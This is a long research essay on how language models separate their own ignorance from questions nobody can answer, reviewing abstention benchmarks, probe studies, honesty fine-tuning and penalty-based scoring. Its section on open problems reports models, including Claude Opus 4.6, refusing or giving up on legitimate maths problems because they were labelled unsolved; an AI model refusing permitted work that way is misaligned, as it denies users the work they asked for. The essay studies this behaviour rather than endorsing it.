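Models without thinking modes also tend to treat questions as ambiguous when the problem lies elsewhere. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 650 cases in which a document was missing, the question was ambiguous, or the task was beyond the model's ability. The model had to choose between searching for documents, asking the user to clarify, and reasoning further. GPT-4o chose correctly in 76% of the ambiguous cases but only 20% of those beyond its ability. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 97% and 2%. When GPT-4o treated a question as ambiguous, it was right 41% of the time. Choosing cases at random would have been right 38% of the time, because 38% of the benchmark was ambiguous. Reasoning training therefore cannot be the only source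 of this bias. But asking the user may be a polite habit from assistant training rather than a judgment about the question.

### Where "nobody knows" would go

UA-Bench has no label for questions whose answers nobody knows, such as the date of Euclid's birth. That question has a single correct answer in principle, which fits "Model Uncertain". It also partly fits "Data Uncertain", which the prompt reserves for questions that would remain unresolved even with all the knowledge now in the world. But the prompt adds that the cause must be an ambiguous or incomplete question, and this question is neither. Either label is therefore defensible. For an open conjecture in mathematics, "Model Uncertain" may be the better choice, because the prompt also assumes the strongest possible reasoning, which might settle the conjecture.

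The benchmark nevertheless counts everything from SelfAware as "Data Uncertain". If Yin and colleagues' sample is representative, about a quarter of those 1,032 questions concern unsettled science, or roughly 260 of UA-Bench's 1,666 unanswerable questions. None of them are in the maths part. The score for unanswerable questions therefore mostly measures whether models notice missing premises, matters of taste and speculation about the future.

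Some labels are doubtful even by the benchmark's own criteria. One SelfAware question is what people born deaf hear when they think. Qwen3-4B replied that it lacked the evidence, and Ren and colleagues marked this wrong because the experience is subjective and varies. But researchers can ask deaf people what they experience, so the model's reply was at least reasonable.

These results have the same wording problem as the probe experiments. The answerable and unanswerable questions come from different datasets, so a model could do well in maths by outputting "Model Uncertain" for anything that looks like an olympiad problem and "Data Uncertain" for anything that looks like schoolwork. Even GPT-5 mini's 89.5 therefore does not prove that it can detect its own limits. Ren and colleagues publish no score for a classifier given only the words of the questions.

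Other tests cover one side of the distinction or replace it with a different one. Şenol and colleagues contrast their benchmark, where the answers are unavailable to the model, with SelfAware, where they are unavailable to anyone, but do not combine the two. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, score models on explaining why a question has no definite answer. The four possible reasons are that the question is incomplete, about the future, based on a mistake, or ambiguous. None of these is a gap in the model's knowledge. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes SOOHAK, a collection of 439 problems from 64 mathematicians, 99 of which are deliberately flawed. SOOHAK tests whether frontier models notice the flaws, but not whether they can distinguish a flawed problem from one that is too hard.

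As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which a model must choose between "nobody knows" and "I don't know". A minimal version would add a fourth output to UA-Bench and include well-posed questions like the one about Euclid.

### Reports about the model or learned phrases

A model can say "nobody knows" by recalling that fact from its training text, but "I don't know" is a claim about the model itself. If the model bases that claim only on which questions are usually hard, it will be wrong whenever the gaps in its own knowledge differ from the usual ones.

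Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that abstention depends on a model's own state, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the probability it gave to its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. The probability from the first round was about ten times as strong a predictor of abstention as the question's difficulty or content.

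They also steered Gemma 3 27B with a direction computed from questions it had answered with high and low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered towards high confidence. The experiment is partly circular because the researchers defined confidence here as the gap between the model's best option and the option to abstain, so the direction may have included a direct push towards abstaining.

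The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and an instruction to choose the fifth option if the model saw no clearly correct one. Every question did have a correct answer. The models' uncertainty therefore led them to choose an option that literally meant the question was faulty, because they had no other way to abstain. A model can thus have a real signal of low confidence but give the wrong reason for abstaining because of how the prompt is worded.

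Other results suggest that a model's phrases of ignorance can be mere convention. Chen and colleagues trained a small model only on Classical Chinese, with no assistant training. It assigned much lower probability to invented historical events than to real ones, so it had some internal signal of what was unfamiliar. But it used phrases like "not known" in 8.3% of replies to familiar kinds of question and only 3.5% of replies to unfamiliar ones. In its training texts, officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. The difference comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, so it is suggestive at best.

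Like Llama 3.1 8B, other assistants express doubt at different rates in different languages. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* reports that Qwen3.6 expressed doubt on 70.1% of the facts it did not know in Arabic but only 21.4% of those it did not know in English. For Gemma 4 12B, the rates were 5.5% in Arabic and 0.1% in English. If expressions of doubt closely tracked a lack of knowledge, the rates should differ far less between languages.

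Even when a model correctly says "I don't know", it may not be drawing on any access to its own state. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict, from the question alone, whether each of them would answer correctly. The two models predicted Qwen's success about equally well, and they also predicted Llama's about equally well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well.

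*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report on their own hidden states. In one, Gemma 3 27B had to rate, on a three-level scale, how strongly its stored knowledge competed with a false statement in the prompt. It was right 42% to 48% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 48% to 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues argue that a report counts as introspection only if it depends on something the input alone does not reveal, and that even this is not enough.

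A model could still report gaps in its knowledge reliably without introspection in that strong sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a self-report can be accurate without the model inspecting its internals, as when a model correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned to do so in training. The known-entity circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku might also make many "I don't know" replies correct, but it responds to names, so it would not help the model choose between "I don't know" and "nobody knows".

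A fairer test of "I don't know" would use questions that one model can answer and another cannot. If each model gave that reply mainly to the questions it could not answer, the wording of the questions could not explain the pattern. Adding questions that nobody can answer would show whether both models switch to "nobody knows" on the same questions.

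## Open problems that a model may be able to solve

"Nobody knows" can be a true reply and still a poor one, because the model may be able to work out the answer. Until July 2026, nobody knew whether the cycle double cover conjecture was true. It concerns graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. It says that if connected dots stay connected whichever single line is removed, some collection of loops covers every line exactly twice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model proved the conjecture in just under an hour, with 64 subagents working in parallel. Just before then, "nobody knows" would have been a true reply, even though the model was able to find a proof.

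Nobody knows Euclid's birthday because the evidence is lost, so an hour of reasoning would not recover it. Nobody knew the answer to the open problem either, but finding it required only work that no one had done.

Whether a model "can produce" an answer also depends on how long it is allowed to work. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved number 74 in all six attempts. One attempt took 15 hours and cost $218, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). If the model had been given only ten seconds to reply, it would probably have guessed.

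### How often models succeed

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it on 20 November with internal Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, have verified the proof.

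Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks progress on a harder set of Erdős's problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of these problems, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and seemed especially difficult and interesting. By 29 October, 17 had been solved, counting solutions by people as well as by models.

Most attempts still fail. In Epoch AI's first test, five models each tried every problem once, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in total, two of them in only one attempt out of three. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a larger effort in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published 372 results. OpenAI counts 63% of these as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems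 posed.

A model that predicts it will fail on a given open problem will usually be right. But it will be wrong often enough that declining to try would mean missing solutions it could have found.

### What models do when a problem is open

*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) gives the clearest report of models declining to work on a problem because it is open. AdaBoost is a machine-learning algorithm that repeatedly changes the weight it gives each training example. In 2012, researchers formally asked whether these weights always settle into a repeating cycle. Wang put the question to three models. Claude Opus 4.6 regularly refused to work on it because it recognised the problem as open, and Wang had the same difficulty with every model during the project.

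The prompt contained the heading "Unsolved problem target", though, so the model did not need to recall that the problem was open. The refusals are evidence of how models respond to that label, but only weak evidence of what they have stored about human knowledge.

Claude helped to solve a problem that it often refused to attempt when asked directly. After about ten failed attempts by GPT-5.4 Pro, Wang asked Claude to summarise the work so far and suggest directions. In its fifth summary, Claude described two routes, one towards a counterexample and one towards a proof, and judged that the proof route probably relied on something false. Wang told GPT-5.4 Pro to look for a counterexample, and it found one.

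Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, noticed a similar effect in late 2025. They made little headway with GPT-5.2 when they told it that nobody knew the answer to a problem, and they learned to word their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were.

OpenAI went further with the cycle double cover conjecture. The full instructions are in OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. They tell the model to

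- assume that a complete proof exists;
- use web search only for background, and not to find out whether the conjecture is open;
- "not answer that it is open", and not return an explanation of why the problem is difficult;
- spend at least eight hours before considering giving up;
- run up to 64 agents on different approaches, some of which look for errors in proposed proofs.

The first instruction is to assume something nobody knew. This was harmless here because the conjecture is true, but the same instruction would have misled a model on AdaBoost, where the answer was a counterexample.

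Other successes apparently needed no such persuasion. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of another Erdős problem and got a solution. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that almost all of its 372 results came from one agent and one prompt. But Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of these results, so the other prompts may also have contained instructions about open problems.

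None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison. Wang says so about the AdaBoost project, and OpenAI's prompt changed many things at once. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that gives models the same problems labelled "open" in one condition and "solved" in another.

The closest experiments use problems that are impossible to solve because they are faulty. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) gives models maths problems with several different prompts, one of which says that the problem is very likely unsolvable. In that paper, "unsolvable" means that information is missing.

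In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang (2026) used pairs of mechanics problems, one valid and one physically impossible. In a follow-up with four models from one provider, Yang replaced the reply option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the models to explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. Wording that makes it easier to reject a problem can therefore keep a model from solving problems it would otherwise have solved. The label "unsolved" might have the same effect, but Yang did not test this.

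### From "nobody has solved it" to "I cannot"

If a model declines a problem because it is open, the reasoning behind the refusal could be reconstructed like this:

1. No person has solved the problem.
2. Able people have worked hard on it.
3. If able people have worked hard on a problem and failed, it is beyond what people can currently do.
4. A model cannot do what people cannot.
5. The model therefore cannot solve the problem.
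6. An attempt that will fail is not worth making.

This was good advice until about 2025, because the fourth premise had very few exceptions. In December 2025, Barreto and Price still believed that no model had solved an open Erdős problem entirely on its own. An attempt could also do harm by producing a convincing false proof. In Wang's project, Gemini Deep Think often produced supposed solutions with flaws that all three models could detect immediately.

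The first premise is less secure than it looks, because some problems listed as open have already been solved. On Christmas Day 2025, Barreto announced a solution to Erdős problem 333, which Bloom's site listed as open. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Scientific American describes a similar case, in which Google's Gemini found that a remark in a 1981 paper had inadvertently solved problem 1089. When a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems marked "open", it solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. The catalogue lacked those nine solutions and most readers didn't know them, but the problems were not cases of collective ignorance.

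For obscure problems, the second premise often fails. Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and turned out to be easy once somebody made a modest effort. Famous problems don't always get much effort either. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggests in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which helps keep it unsolved.

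People can also work hard in the wrong direction, which undermines the third premise. In his unit distance conjecture, Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says mathematicians had long believed that square-grid arrangements were essentially the best possible, until one of its models found better ones in May 2026. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says this belief probably held people back. She thinks the experts who later analysed the solution would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one.

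The fourth premise has now failed too, though it is hard to say how badly. The cycle double cover proof combined methods that people had already tried, so people might have found it with more persistence. People had worked seriously on the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years, so its proof is better evidence that models can go beyond what people manage without them. But Alpöge worked with the models, so the proof is not evidence of what they can do alone.

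An attempt can be worth making even when it will probably fail. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, a 6% success rate means about 17 attempts, or $1,700 to $17,000, for each full solution. That is cheap for a problem that has occupied specialists for decades. It may not be worthwhile for someone who wants one answer today and cannot check a long proof.

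A model may be slow to drop this reasoning because its training text mostly describes earlier and weaker systems. Text written before 2026 almost always supports the fourth premise. A model trained on that text could have new abilities and still predict its own success from how earlier models performed.

The inference matters for the main question because it goes from what people know to what the model can do. If a model really reasons this way, it must represent the two separately at some point, or there would be nothing to infer. The two would also be linked, since being told that nobody has an answer would lower the model's estimate of its own chances. The earlier example of the handshake with Nixon went the other way, from failed recall to the conclusion that something never happened. If each can affect the other, the two signals could rise and fall together even if the model represented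 them separately.

Refusals alone cannot show that a model infers it is likely to fail at a problem because nobody has solved it. A single signal meaning "no answer available" could respond to the word "unsolved" and produce the same reply without any inference. One way to tell these apart would be to add "nobody has solved this" to a problem the model can solve, then use separate probes for "nobody knows" and for expected success. If the two signals are separate and the model infers the second from the first, both readings should change, and blocking the first change should also prevent the second.

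### Are models only saving effort?

A simpler explanation is that models avoid long tasks and use "this problem is open" as an excuse to stop. Sutherland says most of OpenAI's prompt was meant to make the model put in the effort the problem needed. Many mathematicians have had models cite people's failed attempts as a reason not to look for a new proof.

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) also found that frontier agents tended to stop before their time ran out if a problem was too hard. It tested seven agents on 50 research problems, 40 of which people or models had solved during 2026. The agents had to write Lean proofs that two independent checkers accepted. Yao and colleagues attribute the early stopping to difficulty, which can make a model give up whether or not anyone has solved the problem.

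However, lack of effort cannot explain most failures. Epoch AI's setup kept each agent working until it found a proof or reached a limit, and GPT-6 Astra still failed on 66 of the 68 problems in the benchmark run. By contrast, the cycle double cover proof took less than an hour, even though the agents were instructed to spend at least eight. That instruction may still have kept them from stopping after ten minutes.

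The two explanations are also compatible. If training teaches a model to spend less effort where success is unlikely, then a model may spend less effort on a problem labeled "open" because it infers from human failure that it is unlikely to succeed. The explanations still differ on whether the label matters once the amount of work is held fixed.

OpenFrontiers includes 76 problems whose solutions appeared after June 2026, so a model whose training ended before then could not have learned them. A researcher could present each problem as open, as recently solved, or without a label, and either let the model stop when it likes or fix the amount of computation. If the label only changes how much effort models make, it should affect how long they work when they can stop freely, but not how often they succeed when computation is fixed. If it also changes which approaches they try, success rates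 should differ even with fixed computation. The "recently solved" label would be true, so using it would not deceive the model.

Such a test would need many runs. Without access to solutions, none of the seven agents solved more than 7 of the 40 problems, so a drop from 7 solved problems to 4 could easily be due to chance.

### "Unsolved" as a dated fact

Like the cause of the shipwreck, the answers to some open problems become known only after a model's training cutoff. The table lists questions that older training text describes as open.

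| Question | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does AdaBoost always settle into a cycle? | No: Wang and the models found a counterexample in 2026 |
| Was Erdős right about unit distances? | No: an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 |
| Does every bridgeless graph have a cycle double cover? | Yes: GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved it in July 2026 |
| Is the sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + … irrational? | Resolved during 2026 |
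| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes: Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026 |
| Does P equal NP? | Still open on 30 November |

The last question is whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, still called it open on 30 November.

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) studied whether hidden states reveal that a fact may have changed. They used dated records of who held positions such as head of government or sports coach, and who owned certain companies. A fact had "drifted" for a model if the holder or owner in April 2026 was different from the one at the model's training cutoff. In six models with up to 9 billion parameters, they trained a probe to predict drift from the hidden state at the start of the model's answer.

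The probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93 on facts they had not seen. All the questions were about years after each model's cutoff year, to keep the probes from relying on dates. Existing methods for detecting uncertainty or errors averaged only 0.49 to 0.56, partly because models often gave outdated names confidently. Removing ten directions that predicted correctness changed the drift probe's AUROC by at most 0.006. These models therefore represent whether a fact may have changed largely separately from whether their answer may be wrong.

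No hidden state can contain an event that happened after training, so the probe must detect something that makes change likely. The simplest candidate is how often the fact changed in the past. If a position changes hands ρ times a year on average, the chance that it has changed within t years is

s = 1 − e^(−ρt)

For a coaching job that changes hands every two years, ρ is 0.5, so the chance that it has changed hands after one year is 39%. This estimate, which uses nothing from inside the model, had an AUROC of 0.71 on facts with a history of change. The probe scored 0.91 on the same questions, so it detects something beyond the past rate of change.

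Elbadry and colleagues also compared models with different cutoffs on identical questions. When a position had changed hands between the two cutoffs, the older model's probe gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases. They take this as evidence that the signal depends on what each model knows. But each model had its own probe, trained on different labels, so two classifiers given only the text of the questions could also have learned different scores. Training such classifiers on each model's labels would show how much of the difference comes from the models' hidden states.

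The results also do not show that models use the signal. The researchers steered with a related direction, and removing it changed none of 300 replies from Llama 2.

They did not test open problems, which differ from coaching jobs in a way that makes past rates misleading. A problem normally changes status only once, and until recently few did. Fewer than 32 of the most-discussed problems were solved in the 34 years to 2025, a rate of about 1% per problem per year. At the pace of the past six months, a problem open today would have a 54% chance of being solved within a year (1 − 0.68² = 0.54). That pace may not last, particularly if the easier problems are solved first. Still, a model trained mainly on older text would have learned the 1% rate, which gives little indication that "this is open" could be out of date.

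Lists of open problems also become outdated. OpenFrontiers collects 12,151 problem records, and its label "open" means only that the source described the problem as open on a given date. The status of 46% of the records is "unassessed". Yao and colleagues rechecked an earlier version of their benchmark and found that four of its open problems had been resolved during 2026. A probe trained on such a list would learn from wrong labels, and a model that correctly treated a newly solved problem as solved would be marked wrong.

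Web search can help a model find solutions it doesn't know. In OpenFrontiers, one agent with live web access solved 27 of the 40 problems that had already been solved, nearly always after fetching the published solution.

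## What honesty training teaches about each kind of ignorance

A developer might want a model that attempts open problems, admits that it never learned the depth of a lake, and replies that nobody knows Euclid's birthday. Fine-tuning can teach these replies only if each training question is labeled with the right kind of reply. Some researchers base the labels on the model's own failures, and others on questions that people cannot answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so the scoring rule determines which replies the model learns.

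### Labels from the model's own failures

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a base model every question in a training set once and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tuned the model on the questions and correct answers, adding "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. The labels showed only which questions this model could answer.

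The effect spread to questions that nobody can answer. After this training, three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters refused 91% to 97% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, up from 17% to 28%. A single signal for both kinds of ignorance would explain this. But Zhang and colleagues don't report the refusal rate for SelfAware's answerable questions, so the models may have started refusing any question that looked unlike their training data.

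One variant of the method needs no answer key. The researchers asked each question ten times and added "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the most varied answers. In eight of twelve comparisons, this variant was better than the original at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A developer could also label questions like the one about Euclid this way, but ten different birthdays for Euclid would get the same label as ten different depths for the lake. A wrong answer repeated ten times would also count as "sure".

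In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) explain that such labels for what a model does not know depend on its own performance, whereas labels for harmful replies depend on human judgment. They had Llama 2 Chat 13B answer 8,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. One method counted a question as known if at least one of the ten answers was right, and taught the model to decline the rest. Another, called Multisample, kept all ten replies but replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". A question that the model got right seven times would thus appear seven times with the answer and three times with a refusal.

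| Method | Declined when it lacked the answer | Declined what it used to get right | Accuracy | Declined questions about new papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% | 73.7% | 0% |
| A prompt that allows "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% | 28.9% |
| One right answer in ten counts as known | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% | 34.2% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% | 86.2% |

The first three columns of figures are for TriviaQA. The last is for 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, chosen so that the model could not have learned the answers. People know those answers, so the questions are good examples of gaps in the model's own knowledge. Labels that reflected how often the model was right made it admit these gaps more than twice as often as all-or-nothing labels did.

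The loss can be much larger than in this table. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that all-or-nothing labels cut one model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.1% to 28.6%, because it began to refuse questions it could have answered. They give two reasons. Questions with nearly identical hidden states can have opposite labels, as when a model knows the depth of one small lake but not another, so training pushes the model both to answer and to refuse nearly the same input. The labels also go out of date, because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer while the "I don't know" labels stay the same.

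To test the second explanation, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered well. The probability it gave the correct option then rose for 69% of the exam questions where that probability had been below 0.5. A rise from 0.20 to 0.25 would count, so the share of labels that became false must be far below 69%. But the labels were becoming outdated during a short round of training that wasn't meant to teach new facts. After months of learning from new text, a model's old labels would be much more outdated.

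Their remedy is to train a trial copy first and drop any "unknown" question on which the copy improves. A developer can also test each new version of a model and relabel the questions, but this requires many more model runs.

Relabelling still depends on people's answers. Yang and colleagues use the model's performance to determine what it knows, but they measure that performance against TriviaQA's answer key. If every atlas gives the wrong height for a mountain and a model works out the right one, its answer won't match the key, and the training will teach it to say "I don't know".

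### Labels from what people know

Amayuelas and colleagues used the opposite kind of label to fine-tune Llama 2, and the model became better at recognizing known-unknown questions. They kept the source datasets' answers for questions with known answers. For the others, they used a reply that began "The question may be unknown because" and gave a reason written by a crowd worker. They write that this process "aligns model responses to human knowledge".

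The models' accuracy on questions with known answers fell slightly as they learned to express uncertainty about the rest. This may be partly because the labels trained them to answer every question with a known answer, including many whose answers they must have lacked. Even GPT-4 missed more than half of a small sample of questions from the same sources, and the Llama 2 models are much weaker.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a comparison model to give the correct answer to every question, including the roughly 25% that it was unlikely to know. Its accuracy on 1,000 very easy questions fell from 100% to 87.7%, and it almost never declined to answer. They suspect that the training taught it to make answers up. Labels based on what people know could therefore make a model more honest about the Euclid question, which nobody can answer, but less honest about the lake, because the dataset would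 train it to state the depth even if it didn't know it. Amayuelas and colleagues did not test this.

They did find that the new doubts spread to questions with known answers. In one experiment, three copies of a model discussed questions and revised their answers. After the fine-tuning, the share of replies that closely matched a stock phrase of uncertainty rose from 7% to 11% on exam questions and from 6.4% to 13.7% on common-sense questions. The models' accuracy in the discussions also improved. It is unclear whether the models expressed the extra doubt on questions they were getting wrong, and human readers found that the models still expressed uncertainty inconsistently.

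When R-Tuning taught models to refuse questions that fell in their own knowledge gaps, they also refused unanswerable questions. This training had the opposite effect, since doubt learned on unanswerable questions spread to ordinary ones. We would expect both results if the two kinds of ignorance share a mechanism for expressing doubt, like the shared part that Lim and colleagues found in their abstention directions. The results do not show whether the signals that feed this mechanism are also shared.

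A more basic risk is that such labels teach a model to report what people believe, as the human simulator does in the story of the diamond. A list of open problems from early July 2026 would have labelled the cycle double cover conjecture "unknown". Training on that list would have rewarded a model for replying that nobody knows, and a grader using it would have marked a correct proof wrong. Such labels also go out of date quickly if problems are solved at the rate djbinder counted.

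Some theoretical work builds the same problem into its definitions. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, an influential framework by Kalai and Vempala has no separate notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training documents could have produced it, and as a hallucination if not. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something Wikipedia lacks, even a new theorem with a sound proof. The definition is meant for proving results about language models, not for guiding training, but a grader that checks replies only against existing text would apply it in practice.

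Two changes would reduce the risk. Labels can include a date, such as "no solution published by 1 June 2026", so that they stay true after somebody finds a solution. Where a program can check an answer, as Lean does for proofs, the check can replace the label, so that training rewards a correct proof whether or not anyone had found one before. No program can check a birthday for Euclid, so people will still have to provide the labels for lost facts.

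Developers' published honesty rules do not require models to treat consensus as truth. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning", and gives "disagreeing with experts" as an example of where seeking the truth may take courage. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, calls for more attention to views with wider acceptance and better evidence. It also ranks replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking puts "no answer" in the same place whether only the model lacks the answer or nobody has it.

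### A penalty for wrong answers

Most tests of language models do not follow that ranking, because they score a wrong answer and no answer equally, at zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models keep guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

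If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing a random day of the year earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better policy. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth might give partial credit.

Kalai knows his own birthday, so a model that doesn't know it is missing a known fact. Nobody knows Euclid's birthday, so it could not appear in a benchmark of this sort, which needs a correct date for its answer key. The pressure to guess therefore comes entirely from questions that people can answer. If models also invent dates for Euclid, they may be generalizing the guessing they learned from those questions.

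The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If a model has a chance p of being right, its average score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging p − λ + λp > 0 gives p(1 + λ) > λ, so the model should answer only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

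The threshold is 1/2 when λ = 1 and 9/10 when λ = 9. When λ = 0, which is ordinary grading, any nonzero chance is enough. The table applies the rule to four questions. The probabilities are invented, except for the 1 in 365 chance for Euclid's birthday.

| Question | Chance of being right | Average score for answering, λ = 1 | Average score for answering, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Don Quixote*? | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
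| How deep is a lake that the model half remembers? | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| How deep is a lake that the model never learned about? | 0.05 | −0.90 | −8.50 |
| On which day of the year was Euclid born? | 0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |

The penalty changes what the model should do about the half-remembered lake. For the unfamiliar lake and for Euclid, "I don't know" is the best reply under both penalties and earns zero. The score depends only on the chance of being right, so a model gains nothing by distinguishing what it never learned from what nobody knows. A lenient grader that accepts any refusal would also give zero to the false claim that nobody knows how deep the lake is.

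Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold t instead and set the penalty to t/(1 − t), which is the same rule. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. They want existing benchmarks to include the threshold in their instructions, so a model can adjust how cautious it is.

Models that have not trained with a penalty for wrong answers rarely abstain when they are told of one. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a model gets 90% of questions right for one point each and 10% wrong at a penalty of 100, its average score is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, while a model that always abstained would score zero.

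### Training with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore built the penalty into reinforcement learning and called the resulting method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles, using a different penalty for each copy. In these puzzles, some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition maths.

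| Penalty λ | Threshold | Logic puzzles | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | About 15% wrong, almost no abstention | 11.4% wrong |
| 1 | 0.50 | Under 2% wrong, abstains on about 10% of easy and 60% of hard puzzles | 6.25% wrong |
| 10 | 0.91 | Under 1% wrong, abstains on about 10% of easy and over 95% of hard puzzles | 2.75% wrong, abstains on 34% |
| 20 | 0.95 | Abstains on everything | Not tested |

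The model trained with λ = 20 did not follow the formula. The one trained with λ = 10 was right more than 99% of the time when it answered, well above the 95% needed to justify answering under a penalty of 20. When the researchers rescored it with that penalty, it averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while always abstaining would have scored zero. A model trained with λ = 20 should therefore have learned to answer many puzzles too. Perhaps the penalty for wrong answers was so large early in training that the model stopped answering before it had learned to solve the puzzles. The λ = 10 model nearly did the same, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles partway through training before it recovered.

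A model trained to say "I don't know" sometimes says it about questions it could answer with more attempts. When the researchers let the λ = 1 model retry each puzzle it had declined, up to 64 attempts in all, its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. The training had taught it to judge whether its current attempt was likely to succeed. On an open problem, where one attempt in many may find a proof, a model with the same habit would often stop too soon.

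Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to predict their own success instead of abstaining. They asked the model each TriviaQA question and, separately, whether it knew the answer, so that neither reply could influence the other. The reward depended on both replies.

| | Model says it knows | Model says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
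| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

A model with a chance p of answering correctly earns 2p points on average by saying that it knows, and always earns 1 by saying that it does not. So it should claim to know when p is above 0.5, the same threshold as for λ = 1. The extra point for a right answer keeps the model from answering wrongly on purpose to make its claims of ignorance true. The researchers scored many copies of the model with small random changes to their weights, moved the model's weights towards those of the higher-scoring copies, and repeated the process.

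They measured the result with a statistic from psychology:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

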